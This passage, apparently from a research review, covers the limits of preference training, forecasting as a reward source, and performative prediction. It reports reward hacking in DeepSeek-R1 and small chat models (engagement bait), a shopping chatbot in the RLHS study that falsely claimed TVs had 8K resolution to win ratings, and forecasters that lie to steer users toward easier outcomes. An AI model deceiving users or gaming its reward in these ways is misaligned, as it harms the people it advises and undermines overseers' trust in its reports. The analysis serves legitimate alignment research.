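Ordinary preference training leads to the same choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks alternatives by Borda count when the preferences depend on something missing from the model's input. In the example, A beats B, A beats C, and C beats B, each on two questions out of three. The best-fitting scores are 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B.

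Giving the reward model the question as input doesn't help. Perfectly consistent labels give only the order of the three answers, so a reward model with a small penalty on large scores spaces their scores evenly. A then scores one step above C on two questions and one step below it on the third.

A better algorithm could not fix this. If C's answers were worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, every comparison would come out the same, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. C is the best strategy only if its answers are worth more than two thirds, and the comparisons can't show whether they are.

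### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

In the example, choosing A never costs more than a third of the best possible total. With more strategies the loss can be much larger. Theorem 3.3 covers any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any training algorithm that sees only comparisons. For each such pair, there is some objective for which

$$\frac{\text{average quality of the best available model}}{\text{average quality of the trained model}} \ge c\sqrt{m}$$

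where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The theorem allows unlimited, error-free labels, including new ones on request. It does require far more possible questions than strategies or internal types.

An example with 100 strategies shows how the proof works. It divides the questions into ten groups, so that strategy 1 gives the best answer in group 1, strategy 2 in group 2, and so on. Zhao and colleagues show that the questions can be divided so that, however the model learns to sort them into types, about a tenth of the questions in each type come from each group.

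Now train the model on the comparisons. For each type of question it uses some mixture of strategies, and at least one of the first ten must have a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that is strategy 7. The proof fixes the value of the answers only at this point. In group 7, strategy 7's answer is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. In the other nine groups every answer is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the original rankings. The average qualities are then

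$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{trained model: at most } & 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019\\
\text{best model: } & 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109
\end{aligned}
$$

The best model is almost six times as good, but no one could have learned this from the labels, because they would have been the same whichever group mattered.

### How realistic the worst case is

In this construction, nine in ten questions hardly matter, and the remaining tenth are the kind the model neglected. The theorem guarantees that such an objective exists, but people's actual objectives may be very different. In practice, similar questions tend to need similar strategies, and a model can learn that pattern, whereas the proof mixes the groups so that there is no pattern to learn.

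The result also depends on how finely the model can sort questions. If it could distinguish every question, comparisons would be enough, because the only information needed would be which strategy wins on each one. The full theorem has a weaker bound for models that sort finely. By a rough calculation, the square-root bound for 100 strategies and a 7-billion-parameter model needs about ten trillion different questions. People could easily ask that many, but a real model's internal state is a long list of numbers that can take far more than ten trillion values, so it isn't clear what should count as a type.

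The assumption that strategies are fixed matters less. Training may well create new strategies, but the trainer would still need to know which to favour.

### Noisy labels can be more informative

Noisy labels can show how close each contest was, which perfect labels cannot. Suppose a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the quality of each answer as its score. On question 1, A beats C only 52% of the time, while on question 3, C beats A 71% of the time. Over all three questions, C beats A 55% of the time and beats B 63% of the time, so an ordinary reward model would now correctly choose C.

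Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that with labels of this kind the worst-case loss need not grow with the number of alternatives. Their voters are users with different tastes, each of whom may give only one comparison. The loss depends on $\beta$, a measure of how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. At $\beta = 5$, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and the best method's worst-case loss is a factor of about 2.5. As $\beta$ grows, the labels approach perfect reliability and the loss grows without limit, which is consistent with the theorem for noiseless labels.

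Standard preference training has a worst-case loss at least about twice that of this best method, and that loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when a limit keeps the model close to a reference model.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that real noise is so helpful. They prove a second theorem for a variant in which an answer of quality $u_1$ beats one of quality $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Under this rule, an answer of quality 0.9 beats one of quality 0.1 nine times in ten, and 0.009 beats 0.001 just as often. The labels therefore can't show which question matters more, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $m$ itself.

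Real raters' comparisons may be just as uninformative. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the better answer in both cases, so the win rates are about the same even though the second improvement is far more important.

### Backtracking as strategy C

Reasoning models often stop to recheck or restart their work, which researchers call backtracking. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is a real example of strategy C, because it makes most answers a little longer and messier but prevents some serious failures. They examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on ten problems and found that the vast majority of its backtracking corrected nothing. They still consider frequent backtracking a sensible policy, since a model can't reliably detect its own mistakes.

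To see how raters might treat backtracking, they had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers, only one of which used backtracking. Even when they compared the shortest answer of each kind, Gemini preferred the one without backtracking. With standard instructions, it did so in 72% of pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 56% of pairs from the benchmark LiveBench. With minimal instructions, the figures were 78% and 70%.

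Because both answers in every pair were correct, the test measures the cost of backtracking but leaves out its benefit. Suppose a direct strategy is right on 60% of questions and a backtracking strategy is right on those and another 30%. When both are right, the rater prefers the direct answer 78% of the time. When only one is right the rater picks it, and when both are wrong the rater flips a coin. The backtracking strategy then wins

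$$0.6 \times 0.22 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.48$$

of the comparisons, so preference training would slightly favour the direct strategy, which is right much less often. If the direct strategy were right on only half the questions, backtracking would win 56%. Comparisons should therefore discourage backtracking mostly on fairly easy questions, or where raters can't recognize a wrong answer.

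A developer can also keep the reasoning out of the comparison. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness reward depends only on the final summary, so messy reasoning doesn't lower it. The theorem still applies to the final answers, but the argument that raters will penalize backtracking no longer holds.

### Training reasoning on a preference reward

After DeepSeek-R1 came out, some people on internet forums questioned the assumption that reasoning models improve only on tasks with checkable answers. They pointed out that developers already know how to fit a reward model to people's preferences and could use it to reinforce whatever reasoning leads to the preferred replies. Judging is often easier than producing. For example, many people who can't write good fiction can recognize it. Sceptics replied that with enough training, higher scores from the reward model would no longer mean better replies.

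DeepSeek-R1's second stage of reinforcement learning gives some support to both sides. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report scores after each stage of training in the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge chat replies, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Stage completed | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 |
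|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a small set of examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with preference rewards added | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks had little effect on the chat scores, which then rose sharply in the last stage. That stage also included checkable problems, so the preference reward may not account for the whole gain. DeepSeek-AI also used Arena-Hard's own prompt format to generate preference labels by machine, so part of the gain may come from learning to write answers that such judges rate highly. Longer training led to reward hacking, in which the reward kept rising while performance in programming contests fell, much as the sceptics had predicted.

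Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested this more directly in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They trained pairs of small models on about 7,500 real user requests, with rewards from a conventional reward model. In each pair, only one model reasoned before replying. With GRPO, reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 31.8 to 39.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reasoning also did better in a human evaluation of another of their models. Trained judges, by contrast, had gained from reasoning mostly in mathematics and code.

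The training also changed how the best model planned. Before reinforcement learning, it usually worked through an outline in order. Afterwards, it often went back to revise earlier parts of the plan, similar to the backtracking that preference labels supposedly suppress. The reward model scored only the final reply, so it could not penalize a messy plan.

Reasoning gave no substantial advantage on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A weaker reward model led to much lower chat scores, with or without reasoning. Both kinds of model also learned to exploit the reward. Those without reasoning overused surface features such as bullet lists, while those with reasoning used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

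These results are good evidence that preference rewards can train useful reasoning. They are consistent with the theorem, which is about how far a model falls short of the best one available. Nobody knows how good the best available chat model would be, so the shortfall could still be large.

### Asking people for numbers

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues favour adding some numerical scores. In the election version of the problem, on the order of $(\log m)^2$ scores are enough to keep the worst-case loss below a fixed factor. A simpler option is to have raters declare a tie unless one answer is much better. If answers worth 1 and 0.9 count as tied, with half a point each, strategy C gets 4.5 Borda points and A gets 3.

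Whitfill and Slocum, who tried collecting numbers, start from a simpler proof that comparisons aren't enough. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a question of style. Two developers might agree about which answer is better on each question but disagree about which question matters more. They would then give identical comparisons but want different models.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one reply with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers said each judgement took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled these hypothetical amounts for each labeller, then modified DPO to fit the size of each preference with a squared-error loss.

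In one experiment, labellers judged replies to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. The modified method favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. This experiment tests the trade-off at issue, though the labellers may have made their overall choice by adding up the amounts they had just given.

The gains from full training on the collected data were smaller.

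| Measure | Ordinary DPO | With payment amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The modified method did better on the differences people valued most and worse on style, as expected if it sacrifices style to improve on those differences. But both models won so rarely on Arena-Hard that the result is weak evidence of how much a strong model would gain.

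Graded labels, such as "slightly better" or "much better", are a compromise between comparisons and prices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a reward model that predicted the exact grade for about 55% of new pairs and came within one grade for 85%. Grades give some idea of how strong a preference is, but Whitfill and Slocum object that the steps on such scales have no fixed size, so nobody can say how many slight improvements equal one large one.

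### The size of a forecasting error

Resolved forecasts don't have this problem, because a scoring rule measures the size of each error. Suppose two of three events happen. Forecaster A says 100% for all three. Forecaster C says 68% for the two that happen and 32% for the one that doesn't. A is closer on two of the three questions, but A's Brier losses add up to 1 and C's to 0.31. Training on the scores will therefore favour C, even though training only on which forecast was closer would favour A.

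Scores based on single outcomes are noisy, but Zhao and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, ordinary reinforcement learning can find the best available model from noisy scores.

The Brier score depends only on how wrong a forecast was, so a bad forecast about a song's chart position gets the same penalty as an equally bad one about a war. A developer who cares more about wars can multiply the rewards on those questions by a fixed weight without changing which forecast is best, but people still have to decide how large the weight should be.

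## The proposal to scale forecasting as a general training task

Events in every field eventually have outcomes that a trainer can score forecasts against. Levy, who trained small models on market prices for a thesis, therefore wants developers to train models on forecasting at a much larger scale, as do Lee and colleagues.

### The case for scaling

Levy points out that language models imitate human writing on every subject, but reinforcement learning improves them beyond imitation mostly on short, self-contained problems in mathematics and code. Training on forecasting would cover politics, medicine, business and private life, and the labels become available as time passes.

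To teach models to give advice, Levy would also rather reward the answer that experts will agree on later, or the advice that a user will be glad to have followed, than the answer that experts agree on today or that users like. His recent training questions include personal ones such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" The answer is a preference that the user expresses after living with the choice.

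Lee and colleagues point out that a model could answer questions that no prediction market will list, such as which charity best fits one donor's values. It could break a vague question about a policy into measurable ones, such as what GDP will be a year later. It could also estimate an experiment's chance of success before a laboratory pays for it.

The proposal is to collect more than 100,000 training questions from markets, public databases and the web. Economic databases alone could supply hundreds of thousands. However, many economic indicators rise and fall together, so a model may learn little more from a thousand questions about one boom than from a few dozen, and what it learns may not hold in a recession.

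Using older events would help, but many of their outcomes are already in models' training data. Lee and colleagues suggest using comparisons whose outcomes models have memorized poorly. They cite an experiment that trained a model on about 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair did better on benchmarks. The model was right on 77% of 1,500 later pairs, while systems without this training did no better than guessing.

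The proposal also includes inventing alternative histories. For a SpaceX launch that succeeded, for example, a language model would write news reports leading up to a failure, and the forecaster would have to follow the reports instead of its memory. To keep the mix of outcomes realistic, the trainer would use a model's own estimate of the launch's chance of success. This could teach a forecaster to use evidence, but it can't correct the estimate. If the model wrongly estimates that such launches succeed 60% of the time, about 60% of the invented launches will succeed.

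The evidence that scale helps is still limited. Adding 100,000 generated questions barely improved the Polymarket forecaster, and OpenForecaster's better calibration on other tests doesn't show that training on forecasting improves a model's advice.

### Forecasts that change the event

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Lee and colleagues give the example of an AI system that predicts a recession, frightens investors and so harms the economy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, uses the term "performative prediction" for predictions that can change what they predict. Such a forecast may make itself come true or make itself wrong.

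Suppose investors read a forecast that a startup will fail, and publishing a probability of $p$ makes the chance of failure $0.2+0.6p$. An honest forecast has to match the chance after publication, so $p = 0.2+0.6p$, which gives 50%. The expected Brier loss is

$$(0.2+0.6p)(1-p)^2+(0.8-0.6p)p^2 = 0.2+0.2p(1-p)$$

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
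| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.238 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.238 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The honest forecast has the worst score. A forecast of 100% is 20 points too high, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.09.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no strictly proper scoring rule always favors honesty when a forecast can influence the outcome. For each rule, there are cases with exactly one honest forecast in which another forecast scores better. If the influence varies smoothly, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% scores best only in rare coincidences.

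The size of the distortion depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. For example, if the chance is $0.56+0.2p$, where $p$ is the forecast, the honest forecast is 70%, but the best-scoring one is about 77%, which gives the event a 71% chance.

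When a forecast influences the event it predicts, more than one forecast can be accurate. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the AI has no incentive to choose the forecast that makes a run less likely. Under the paper's formula, a forecast of 100% would raise the chance of a run to 94.6% and reduce the expected loss to 0.054.

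For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the trainer likes, if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But such a rule must punish errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others. In the startup example, one of their exponential rules could hold the forecast within one percentage point of the resulting chance. A small error at 67% would then be punished about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error at 50%, so the model would learn little about events near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee near-honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead adds audits to the theoretical model and finds a simple class of rules that deters manipulation.

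### When training restores the influence

Training on resolved events avoids the problem. The startup has already failed or survived, so nothing the model writes can change the result, and an honest forecast again has the best expected score. This holds for both Levy's replayed past and the dated archive that Ye and colleagues use. It also holds for live questions if nobody acts on the forecasts, or if nobody can influence the event, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas.

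Forecasts can again influence the outcomes they are scored on when people read them before the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the effect of this influence depends on the training algorithm. A method that treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it tends to settle on an honest forecast. Policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, reinforce whatever scored well, including forecasts that scored well because they changed the event.

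GRPO can prevent this in some designs. Suppose a developer publishes an 80% forecast that the startup will fail, and scores a group of unpublished rollouts on the same outcome. With that forecast published, the chance of failure is 68%, so training favours a forecast of 68%. If the developer publishes 68% for the next such startup, the chance falls to about 61%, and further rounds approach the honest 50%. No rollout gains from having changed the event, because all of them are scored on the same outcome.

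An adviser that talks to many people lacks this protection. Each user sees a different rollout, and each rollout's reward depends on what that user then does. If advice had the same influence as the startup forecast, training would favour forecasts of 0% and 100%.

Training on resolved questions may not be a complete safeguard either. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that a model trained entirely on history could later be used where it knows its forecasts have influence. If training has taught it to seek a high score, it might use that influence to raise its score. Competition between forecasting companies could have the same effect, since customers would favour models with good live records, however they got them.

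Retraining can also go wrong without any manipulation. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that certain patients are in danger, doctors treat them, and most recover. A new version trained on those results may learn to predict that such patients are safe. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) says that naive updating can make models worse in such settings, and describes this problem as particularly relevant to health care.

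### Approval before and after the result

Users often rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out. Their rating is then a forecast of how satisfied they will be later, and the chatbot can influence that forecast. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the evaluator sees a simulated result of the advice before rating it.

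In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a chatbot advised a shopper choosing among three products. The chatbot could see features hidden from the shopper, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated what happened after the purchase and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons.

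They measured the real value of the advice separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and real value both rose, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions had the feature. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

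Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally before they knew the result, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance. Checking whether a television has a feature is also much easier than simulating how a career change will work out.

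Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator needn't be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive. If the simulator doesn't receive the chatbot's words as input, the chatbot can't improve a product's simulated result by exaggerating. An inaccurate simulator would still train the chatbot to give bad advice, though. For example, if expensive televisions never broke in the simulation, the chatbot would learn to recommend them.

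Levy's regret questions could use people's real later judgements instead of the simulator, but this would mean waiting for them. A forecast could also influence those judgements, since someone told they had a 95% chance of being happy with a move might be more willing to say they are.

### The option nobody took

A person who leaves a job can say later whether they regret it, but nobody sees how staying would have turned out. The outcomes available for training on any choice therefore come only from people who made that choice, and those people may differ from the ones who didn't.

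Suppose 1,000 people are thinking of quitting their jobs. Of these, 200 have a good offer elsewhere, and 80% of them would be glad to have quit. Only 30% of the other 800 would be glad. If only the people with offers quit, a model that doesn't know about the offers learns to forecast an 80% chance of being glad. That forecast matches the observed rate, so further training with a proper scoring rule won't change it. But if all 1,000 quit on the model's advice, only 40% would be glad.

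Even without this bias, a forecaster can gain by steering people towards the more predictable option. Hudson explains the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm that also works with the Brier score. Option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 25% chance. The user picks the option with the higher forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | User picks | Expected Brier loss | Chance of success |
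|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 0.250 | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | B | 0.188 | 25% |

The false forecast for A improves the score and halves the user's chance of success. Nobody discovers the lie, because nobody tries A.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that ordinary scoring rules can't elicit honest forecasts across all the ways forecasts might affect choices. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the choice turns out, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. If success earns 1 point and the bonus is 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss, an honest forecast earns 0.65 points on average and the lie earns 0.41. This remedy works, but it gives the forecaster a stake in what happens, which proponents of pure forecasters want to avoid.

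Their other remedy subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss, so that an easy event no longer scores better than a hard one. Honest forecasts for A and B then both have an expected loss of zero, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. To estimate the unavoidable part, the trainer needs, for each option, at least two comparable cases in which someone chose it, and most big personal decisions have no close match. Neither remedy fixes the bias in the quitting example, because Boeken and colleagues assume that, in settings where people act on the forecasts, no hidden factor affects both the choice and its result.

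Hudson makes two or more forecasters compete instead. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, and the user believes the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster lies about A, an honest rival who says 50% gets A chosen and beats the liar by 0.09. Steering the user to B doesn't help, because any gain from an easier event goes to the rival as well. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In a toy experiment, this competition removed manipulation a model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

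The competitive score has the same form as the advantage in RLOO, and the GRPO advantage differs only by a constant factor if it isn't divided by the standard deviation. A trainer could therefore create much the same contest by showing a user all the rollouts on a decision and scoring them on the single result.

### Whether a forecaster is safer than an agent

Levy thinks a forecaster far better than any human could solve most of humanity's problems, perhaps more slowly than an AI that acts for itself but with less danger. Its only output would be a probability, and its reward would depend only on what happened. While researching, it could read but not change anything. He accepts that such a model would still need to be isolated from the outside world.

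A short program could turn this forecaster back into an agent. It would query the forecaster for the chance that each of a thousand plans will succeed, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. Lee and colleagues present the use of forecasts inside AI agents as one of the benefits. A forecaster's safety therefore depends on what people connect to it as well as how they train it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more cautious design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals and could also act as a check on agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for this design. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset to estimate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the same evidence. The dataset would record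 most texts as claims someone made, such as "the bank's chairman said that the bank is sound", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

Training would never reward a version of the predictor for the effects of its published forecasts. If developers later observed those effects, they could add them as ordinary facts to the data for a new version. Training on questions resolved long ago seems compatible with this rule, since the model's forecasts had no effect on the outcomes. Rewarding a model based on whether the users it advised felt regret would break the rule, and so would choosing the version whose live forecasts had the best record.

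Bengio and colleagues bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with about the same training loss. The second is the factor by which training might accidentally raise that share. As a made-up example, if the share were one in a million and training raised it at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure them for a real system, and they leave the method for labelling claims and facts to later work. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse.

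Their design allows for forecasts that influence the events they predict. The predictor would estimate what would happen after each possible announcement, and separate code would choose among the self-consistent announcements by published criteria. In the bank example, the code could choose 10% over 90% because a run does harm. People would still have to decide what counts as harm, but they could inspect the decision.

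Another approach is to supervise the reasoning as well as the outcome. Lee and colleagues suggest training a reward model on experts' choices between pairs of arguments for a forecast. This would penalize a lucky guess with a bad argument, and a grader could object to reasoning about how to influence the event. But the forecasting model would also learn what experts find convincing, which may hold it back once it forecasts better than they do, and it might learn to leave its real reasons out of its arguments.

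Lee and colleagues also propose scoring related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the polls in October, alongside the main question of whether the candidate will win. Each related question has its own outcome, so nobody has to judge the argument. However, some of these questions would come from a model that already has information about what decided the election, so the choice of questions could give away the result.

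Scientist AI would combine the two kinds of check. It would write its reasons as separate statements, give each a probability and use those probabilities to calculate the forecast. A plausible reason that didn't support the conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, and training would penalize that. Bengio and colleagues concede that a model might still hold beliefs it can't put into words, and the check would miss these.
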